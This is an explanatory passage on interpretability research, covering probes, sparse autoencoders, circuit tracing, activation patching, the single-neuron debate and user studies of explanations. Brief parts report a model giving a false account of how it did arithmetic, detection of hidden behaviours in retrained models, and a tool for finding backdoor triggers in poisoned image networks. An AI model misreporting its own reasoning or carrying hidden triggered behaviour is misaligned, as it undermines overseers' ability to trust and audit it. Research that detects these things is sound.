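Here w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the products, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction in the representation. Researchers can also find a concept direction without training, by taking the average representation of inputs with the property and subtracting the average for inputs without it.

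*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited its probes to a chosen number of neurons, k. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron carries the property, whereas a probe that needs hundreds shows that the property is spread across many neurons.

A flexible probe can succeed by learning the property itself instead of finding it in the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe to predict random labels assigned to words. If a probe gets 95% on the real property and 90% on the random labels, most of its success may come from memorising words.

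Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test for use, a researcher can remove the direction and see whether the output changes. For a direction v of length 1, the new representation is

h − (v · h)v

Removing a direction from a network's representation can also remove part of another feature. Suppose a bank's network stores postal codes along v = (0.6, 0.8) and income along (1, 0), and an applicant's representation is (1, 0). Removing v gives (0.64, −0.48), so the income value falls from 1 to 0.64. If the network now refuses her, the reason may be the lower income value rather than the missing postal code information.

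For some purposes, it is enough to know that a network contains certain information, which a linear probe can detect. *The Story So Far* (2026), a blog post about interpretability methods, calls linear probes "the dumbest possible technique", but Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" because they work. A company can use a probe to detect dangerous requests without knowing what the model does with the information, but an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs to know how the model used it.

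### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which find only properties that somebody thought to look for, sparse autoencoders search for features without labelled examples. Researchers turned to them because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares this to compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from few measurements. If only a few features are active at once, one can work out which combination produced the neurons' activations.

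An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a representation x into a long list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the representation as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few features.

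Suppose x = (3, 4) and the available directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ rebuild x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours d₃. Lowering z₃ from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 for the error but cuts the penalty to 0.495, which brings the total down to 0.4975. Minimising the objective therefore leaves some error in the reconstruction.

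The network itself may still compute with d₁ and d₂ separately. If d₁ stands for missed payments and d₂ for large debts, and the two often occur together in this ratio, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by treating them as one feature. An auditor would then see a single "bad credit" feature, even though the network keeps the two quantities separate.

Autoencoders can produce far more features than people could label. In 2024, OpenAI split GPT-4's representations into 16 million patterns that it called "oft-interpretable". Researchers therefore ask a language model to write a short description of each feature, based on the passages where it is strongest. They test the description by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

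### Comparing trained features with random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each representation from about 20 of them. They gave each autoencoder the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active.

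When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, meaning their squared error was 29% of the error from always guessing the average representation. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

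For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random versions. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder in the same way. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let the decoder's directions move but kept them close to where they started. The main tests used the language model Gemma-2-2B and autoencoders with 73,728 features.

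| Measure | Trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing for concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If largely random features get readable descriptions almost as often as trained ones, a readable description is weak evidence that the network computes with that feature. However, the features in the soft-frozen baseline aren't entirely random, because they still have plenty of room to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 times its length. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the usual tests are too easy than that trained features are meaningless.

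Sparse autoencoders can also perform equally well while learning different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* (2026).

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to trace these connections for a single prompt. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process it at each token. The researchers trained a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an autoencoder, which rebuilds the numbers it receives, a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can take over the layer's calculation.

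The network with the substitute in place is a replacement model. It makes mistakes, so the researchers adapt it to each prompt. They add an error term to every layer that corrects the difference from the original, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. The adapted model gives exactly the original output, and each feature's total input is now a simple sum:

contribution of feature s to feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

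If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4, and its connection to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature. In the attribution graph, features are points and these contributions are arrows. A program then removes the weak arrows, and a person groups similar features.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for naming a capital, activated features that promote "Austin". A weaker path led directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for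 the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name California's capital.

On O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Ameisen compares the method to biology: researchers look for the parts of a model that "light up", then turn one off to see whether the model stops doing what they think that part does. He says the team also found that models often select words several tokens before producing them, although they output one token at a time.

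### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure is not a success rate for prompts in general. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is the error terms, which make the output exact by adding whatever the features fail to explain, as the residual does in Steerling-8B. Suppose the "Austin" feature receives 2 from Texas, 1 from the capital features and 3 from error terms. The sum is correct, but half of it is unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoder without corrections in a small 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time.

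Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. The graph can show that information moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to that word. When a decision depends on which part of a long document the model attends to, the choice of where to attend could be the most important step.

Testing the graph in the original model guards against some of these errors. But some tests set features to negative multiples of their normal strength, a state the network never produces. Such tests may fail the validity condition, so a smaller change that still has the predicted effect is better evidence.

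### Reasoning that a model cannot report

Tracing can also test whether a model accurately explains its own reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from text written by people, and learned the addition separately.

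In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used global workspace theory, an idea from psychology, to study which of a language model's internal reasoning steps it can put into words. According to the theory, people can report information only when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once. If models have a similar division, asking one for an explanation might reveal a step such as "Dallas is in Texas" but not the two addition paths, even if the model reports everything it can. An auditor would then need tracing to find the steps the model can't report.

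### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much a neuron, feature or whole layer matters by copying its values from one run of the network into another. The method also works outside language models. *What can activation patching tell us about adversarial examples*, a student report from Stanford University, uses it to study how image networks process deliberately altered images.

Suppose a tester uses the Dallas sentence as the clean prompt and replaces "Dallas" with "Oakland" for the corrupted one. She measures the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento", which is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. She then runs the corrupted prompt again, but gives one component the values it had in the clean run. The score rises to 2, so

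share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

Putting the component's clean values into the corrupted run restores three quarters of the difference between these two prompts. This fraction doesn't measure the component's share of the computation, because the component may only pass on the word "Dallas" for later layers to turn into "Texas". Patching the layers before and after it can help locate the step where "Texas" first appears.

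A component can also be essential even though copying its values restores nothing. Both prompts ask for a capital, so a component that recognises this has about the same values in both runs. To find it, the tester needs a different corrupted prompt, such as one that asks for the state's largest city.

The shares need not add up to 1 either. In the bank's small network, the two warning signs can be treated as components, both present in the clean run and both absent in the corrupted one. Under the capped sum, restoring either sign alone restores the whole difference, so the shares add up to 2. Under the product, restoring either sign alone changes nothing, so they add up to 0. The tester should also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted values into the clean run. Corrupting one sign then changes nothing under the capped sum but removes the whole difference under the product. Together,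 the two tests show whether one sign is enough or both are required.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough for a program to list every candidate explanation. They found "overwhelming evidence" that none of the cases had a unique explanation.

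First, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. For example, a network might have two neurons that each detect whether an applicant has at least one warning sign, and either neuron might be enough to cause a refusal. Each neuron is then a complete circuit on its own.

One circuit could also have several interpretations, and the network's arithmetic does not determine which is right. For example, a neuron whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if "high" means "true". If "low" means "true", it computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

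Researchers can instead start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't give a unique answer either. Several algorithms could match the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's representations. For example, a network that detects when exactly one of two signs is present might be computing "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

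These networks are tiny, so the experiments don't show how often language models have rival circuits. But nobody can list every candidate circuit in a language model, so finding one that works doesn't rule out others. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which an explanation must satisfy several complementary criteria. A tester with two candidates can look for an intervention for which they predict different results, and should report both if she can't find one.

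### The dispute over single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are approximations that researchers train on top of the network, and they would be less necessary if people could read the neurons directly. Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), which he calls a working hypothesis, argues that people mostly can. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and he earlier helped to popularise the idea of superposition.

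His best-known example is a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The new description is better than "cats and cars" because it predicts responses to other objects.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error from sampling is about four percentage points, so the estimate depends much more on what counts as one meaning. He also estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. If the two poles were independent,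 they would each have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and those two jobs could still differ.

The essay says the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". *I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary on the essay, warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still have unrelated meanings. One of Cammarata's own cases supports this objection. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The history explains how the neuron acquired these meanings, but someone who knew only that it detects "iy" would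 not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". If any chain of associations counts as one meaning, nearly every neuron could be said to have a single meaning.

Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee they know everything a neuron does, especially in combination with others. In an example from the *Hindustan Times*, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

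### The technical paper and the replies

Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero for each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have one computational role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but acknowledged that some are "genuinely polysemantic", with several unrelated meanings.

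AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested by prediction:

- A language model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Switching off a neuron damages the model's predictions. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable, in the range where the neuron fires strongly.
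- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right, but the first is easier to pass than it seems. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the others, there will be about 50 false alarms for every real case. The repair test is more demanding, and about a quarter of the repairable damage remains unexplained.

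In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the name "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

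This answers one objection to studying neurons, but Shone and Dunlap also confirm that facts are spread across many neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, although most of those changed represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, which is closer to the purpose of an explanation than detecting harmful text is.

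The pseudonymous paper *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found holds in other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models tested. Nobody had reviewed the study when it appeared, but it shows why percentages can mislead, because a larger model can use a smaller share of its neurons and still leave more of them to interpret.

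A circuit for one answer may need far fewer neurons than are needed to preserve all of a model's predictions. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be both small and faithful. Unlike transcoder features, neurons also meet the nativeness condition automatically, so it makes sense to try them first.

### From a readable neuron to a reason

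Suppose an auditor examines a bank's network and accurately labels two neurons, one that fires for missed payments and another that fires for large debts. An applicant with both warning signs activates both neurons, and the network refuses her. The auditor still can't tell whether paying off the debts would have helped, because that depends on how the network combines the two neurons. It could use a capped sum, in which case missed payments alone could be enough for a refusal, or a product, which requires both warning signs.

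Switching off only the debt neuron would answer the question here, but each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so in a larger network she has to choose which to test. This is why Nanda's objection about combinations matters in practice. A complete dictionary of neurons would not by itself show what the network does with them.

Average results don't settle an individual case either. Removing the weakest activations may raise the loss by only 2.9% over a large collection of text, yet reverse the decision for an applicant close to the bank's threshold. Before the auditor gives this applicant a reason, she should run two tests, since even a neuron with a clear label can fail both. To test coverage, she should leave the neurons in her explanation unchanged, set the others to values they take for ordinary applicants, and check that the network still refuses. To test agreement,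 she should change the neurons she has named and check that the score moves by the amount she predicted.

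## Checking whether explanations help the people who use them

If the auditor's explanation passes both tests, she can give the applicant a true reason for the refusal, but the applicant may misread it or not know what to do with it. A faithful explanation can also be unreadable, like the lists of several hundred prototypes that guaranteed some bird classifications. And a false explanation can raise people's trust in a network, as the bank's refusal sentences did. Tests without users can't detect these problems, so researchers also have to give people explanations and measure what they do with them.

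### How rarely researchers test with people

Few researchers publish tests of whether explanations help the people who use them, though probably more do than the widely quoted figure of 0.7% suggests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news report *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* gives the count as 126 of 18,254 papers. The paper it covers, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), gives 128, which also rounds to 0.7%.

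Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research literature, for terms such as "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers. They kept the 253 in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested their method with people.

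The search words did not include "study", so the reviewers never saw papers whose abstracts mentioned only a "user study", and 0.7% is a lower bound. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The share depends heavily on which papers are counted, but all these figures are low for a field that claims to make AI understandable to people. Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a similar imbalance at three machine learning conferences, where most accepted papers on explanation proposed new methods and very few dealt with evaluation.

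Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that contained obvious mistakes.

### DARPA's four conditions

To measure the effect of an explanation, a study has to compare people who see an AI system's predictions with explanations to people who see the same predictions without them. A comparison with people who work alone can't isolate that effect, because correct predictions may help people even when the heat maps shown with them are meaningless.

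DARPA planned its evaluations around this comparison. Gunning and Aha list four conditions:

- The system gives its predictions without explanations.
- The system explains every prediction.
- The system gives partial explanations, which can show which of their features matter.
- Participants use a leading system that was not built to explain itself.

The last condition matters because building in explanations can change a network's accuracy. Suppose people decide 75% of cases correctly with an explainable network's predictions alone, 80% when they also see its explanations, and 84% with a more accurate ordinary network. The explanations add five percentage points, but these people would still do better with the ordinary network.

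DARPA planned to assess explanations against criteria set in advance and to ask users how satisfied they were. It also planned to measure whether users could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did their task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor measure of understanding. According to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), which draws lessons from work in DARPA's programme, people form very wrong ideas of how an AI works and are often hard to talk out of them.

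### Predicting what the model will do

In one kind of study, participants see examples of a network's outputs with explanations, then predict its outputs for new inputs. A control group sees the same examples without the explanations. This test resembles the agreement condition, except that a person makes the prediction.

Researchers who test an explanation by asking people to predict a network's output should score the predictions against that output, not the correct answer, and include enough cases where the network is wrong. If a network is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the correct answers can predict 90% of its outputs without understanding the network.

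*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 slide set by Turek, the manager of DARPA's programme, describes a study in which radiologists saw training examples chosen to explain how a network recognised collapsed lungs. They predicted the network's decisions better than they predicted whether the patient had the condition, so they weren't simply giving their own diagnosis. Crediting the examples for this would require a comparison with radiologists who saw only the network's decisions.

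Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three real-world scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so a developer can't assume that heat maps that helped with one task will help with another.

### Telling right decisions from wrong ones

People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong answers. Suppose loan officers review 100 of a network's decisions, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group sees only the decisions, while the other also sees explanations.

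| | Decision only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Officers' own correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

With explanations, the officers accept 94 of the model's decisions instead of 82, which looks like greater trust. Their accuracy stays the same, because they accept six more right decisions and six more wrong ones. Over-reliance, the share of wrong decisions they accept, rises from 50% to 80%. Only a study that reports right and wrong decisions separately would show this increase.

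*HIVE* (2021) reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants on four designs: Grad-CAM heat maps, the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and BagNet, which classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches. The explanations led participants to trust the networks' predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and participants could not use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

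*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to parts of this design. HIVE's participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people judge very differently. They also couldn't see the similarity values, and the prototypes they saw were sorted by class, although many prototype networks don't work that way. The objection about similarity values has some force, since a ProtoPNet's score depends on them. Someone who can't see whether a match has a similarity of 6.5 or 0.7 lacks the information needed to judge it. But Grad-CAM has no prototypes, so the way HIVE presented them doesn't explain the poor results for heat maps.

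Changing how people use the system may help more than changing the explanation. Suh and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking them to make their own decision first.

### Finding a planted fault

Researchers can also plant a fault and see whether explanations help people find it. They might add a small mark to every training picture of one class, so that the network learns to rely on the mark. Some participants should get a network without the fault, because otherwise someone who suspects every network would get a perfect score. A control group should see only the predictions.

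In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), researchers planted misleading cues and randomly assigned practitioners to two groups, only one of which they told about possible misleading cues. They conclude that explanations can reveal a network's reliance on a visible cue if the practitioner already knows about the cue, but the methods they tested could not reliably detect reliance on an unknown cue. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on the postal code can look for this in the explanations, but she can't count on them to alert her if she doesn't already suspect it.

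*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all. However, its scores rate the explanation methods, not how well people use them, and a person may miss a difference that a calculation detects.

People may do better with a tool that lets them test their suspicions. Turek describes one from Carnegie Mellon University for finding "poisoned" image networks, which someone has secretly trained to give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in the picture. The user generates altered images that suggest what the trigger looks like, then tries possible triggers on the network. As of September 2020, a person with this tool outperformed automated systems. That comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the tool, because it didn't include people working without it.

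### Doing a task with the AI

The most direct way to test whether explanations help is to have people use them in the job they are meant for. Researchers should compare their results with those of people who see only the AI's predictions, and preferably also with those of people who work without the AI, since the AI may not help at all.

In a study of 286 people, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared giving no explanation with giving several kinds, including decision trees, counterfactuals and past cases. It reports that counterfactual explanations had benefits and confidence scores had shortcomings. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) is more pessimistic, concluding from its own user studies that popular, general-purpose methods did not improve people's performance on the real-world uses that had motivated them.

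DARPA's studies, with about 12,700 participants in total, suggest why results differ. Turek reports that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen it. Users still preferred systems that explained their decisions, so preference is a poor guide to whether explanations help. He also says that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. This finding and HIVE's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because an explanation helps someone catch a mistake only if it looks different when the network is wrong.

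DARPA can't say which method helped most. It had planned to test the teams' systems on common problems but decided it would learn more from a wider range of tasks. Its evaluators instead scored how well each team had designed its user study. In 2021, the programme's managers concluded that no kind of explanation suits everyone, and that user studies were still the gold standard, though their measures needed more work. The managers had also hoped for a computational model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too ambitious.

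### Reading a language model's reasoning

A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, so a user may give up before reaching the step that matters. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a second language model to divide the text into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarise each one. The tool shows the phases as blocks or along a timeline, and the reader can open any phase to see the original words.

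Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, each with a different problem. The table gives medians, except in the last row.

| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the participant's summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the text was checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Perceived workload (lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
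| People who correctly judged the model's answer (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |

People found the displays easier, and all but one preferred them. Comprehension also improved, but this was partly to be expected, because the displays directly showed the share of checking and included summaries of the reasoning. People didn't get better at judging the answer, but the problems were so easy that 17 of 18 people judged it correctly from the raw text, which left almost no room for improvement.

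Participants in all three conditions saw the reasoning, so the study can't show whether reading it is better than seeing the answer alone. Finding out would require a fourth group that sees only the answer, and harder problems that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Does helping people show that an explanation is faithful?

Felder and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the text ReTrace displays matches the model's internal process. If the model reached its answer another way, a clearer display would only help people learn a false account. The saliency maps that helped radiologists find lung lesions may also misrepresent how the model reached its answers. A user study can also support a narrower claim, such as the DisParQ study's claim about the consistency of prototypes.

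The lack of a benefit doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful either. The task may be too easy, or the explanation too long.

The fact that an explanation helps people is evidence that it is faithful to the network only if a false explanation could not have given them the same benefit. Suppose every past customer of the bank had both warning signs or neither, so the capped sum and the product agree on all of them. The bank uses the capped sum. One group of loan officers is correctly told that either sign is enough for a refusal. Another group is given the explanation for the product, that a refusal requires both signs. Both groups predict the network's decisions on past customers perfectly. But for an applicant whose only warning sign is large debts, the first group correctly predicts a refusal and the second wrongly predicts an approval.

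A study can test whether explanations help because they are accurate by giving one group explanations from a different network with similar accuracy. If this group does as well as people given the real explanations, the benefit doesn't depend on the explanations being true of the network in use. If it does worse at predicting how the network responds to changed inputs, the real explanations must contain some correct information about that network, though they may still leave out much of what it does.

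### What a combined evaluation should report

An evaluation should report results for faithfulness and for users separately, because a single score would hide which one is poor. It should say who and how many took part, and whether they resemble the intended users, since students may not read an explanation as a doctor or pilot would. It should also describe what each control group saw, separate cases where the network was right from those where it was wrong, and report how long people took. Finally, it should state the uncertainty in the results, since with 18participants a difference of one correct answer could easily be due to chance.

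The bank's report might contain these invented figures:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanation predicts the score on changed applications to within 0.5 points | 92% |
| Officers predict the decision on those applications, with explanations | 78% |
| The same, with explanations from another network | 60% |
| The same, with decisions only | 61% |
| Officers accept wrong decisions, with explanations | 48% |
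| The same, with decisions only | 50% |

The explanations describe the network well, and the officers have learned something true from them. But the officers still accept almost as many wrong decisions as before, so the bank shouldn't count on them to catch the network's mistakes. It could try a clearer display or have officers decide before they see the network's answer. If the first figure were 40%, neither change would make the explanations true, and the bank would need a different explanation method.
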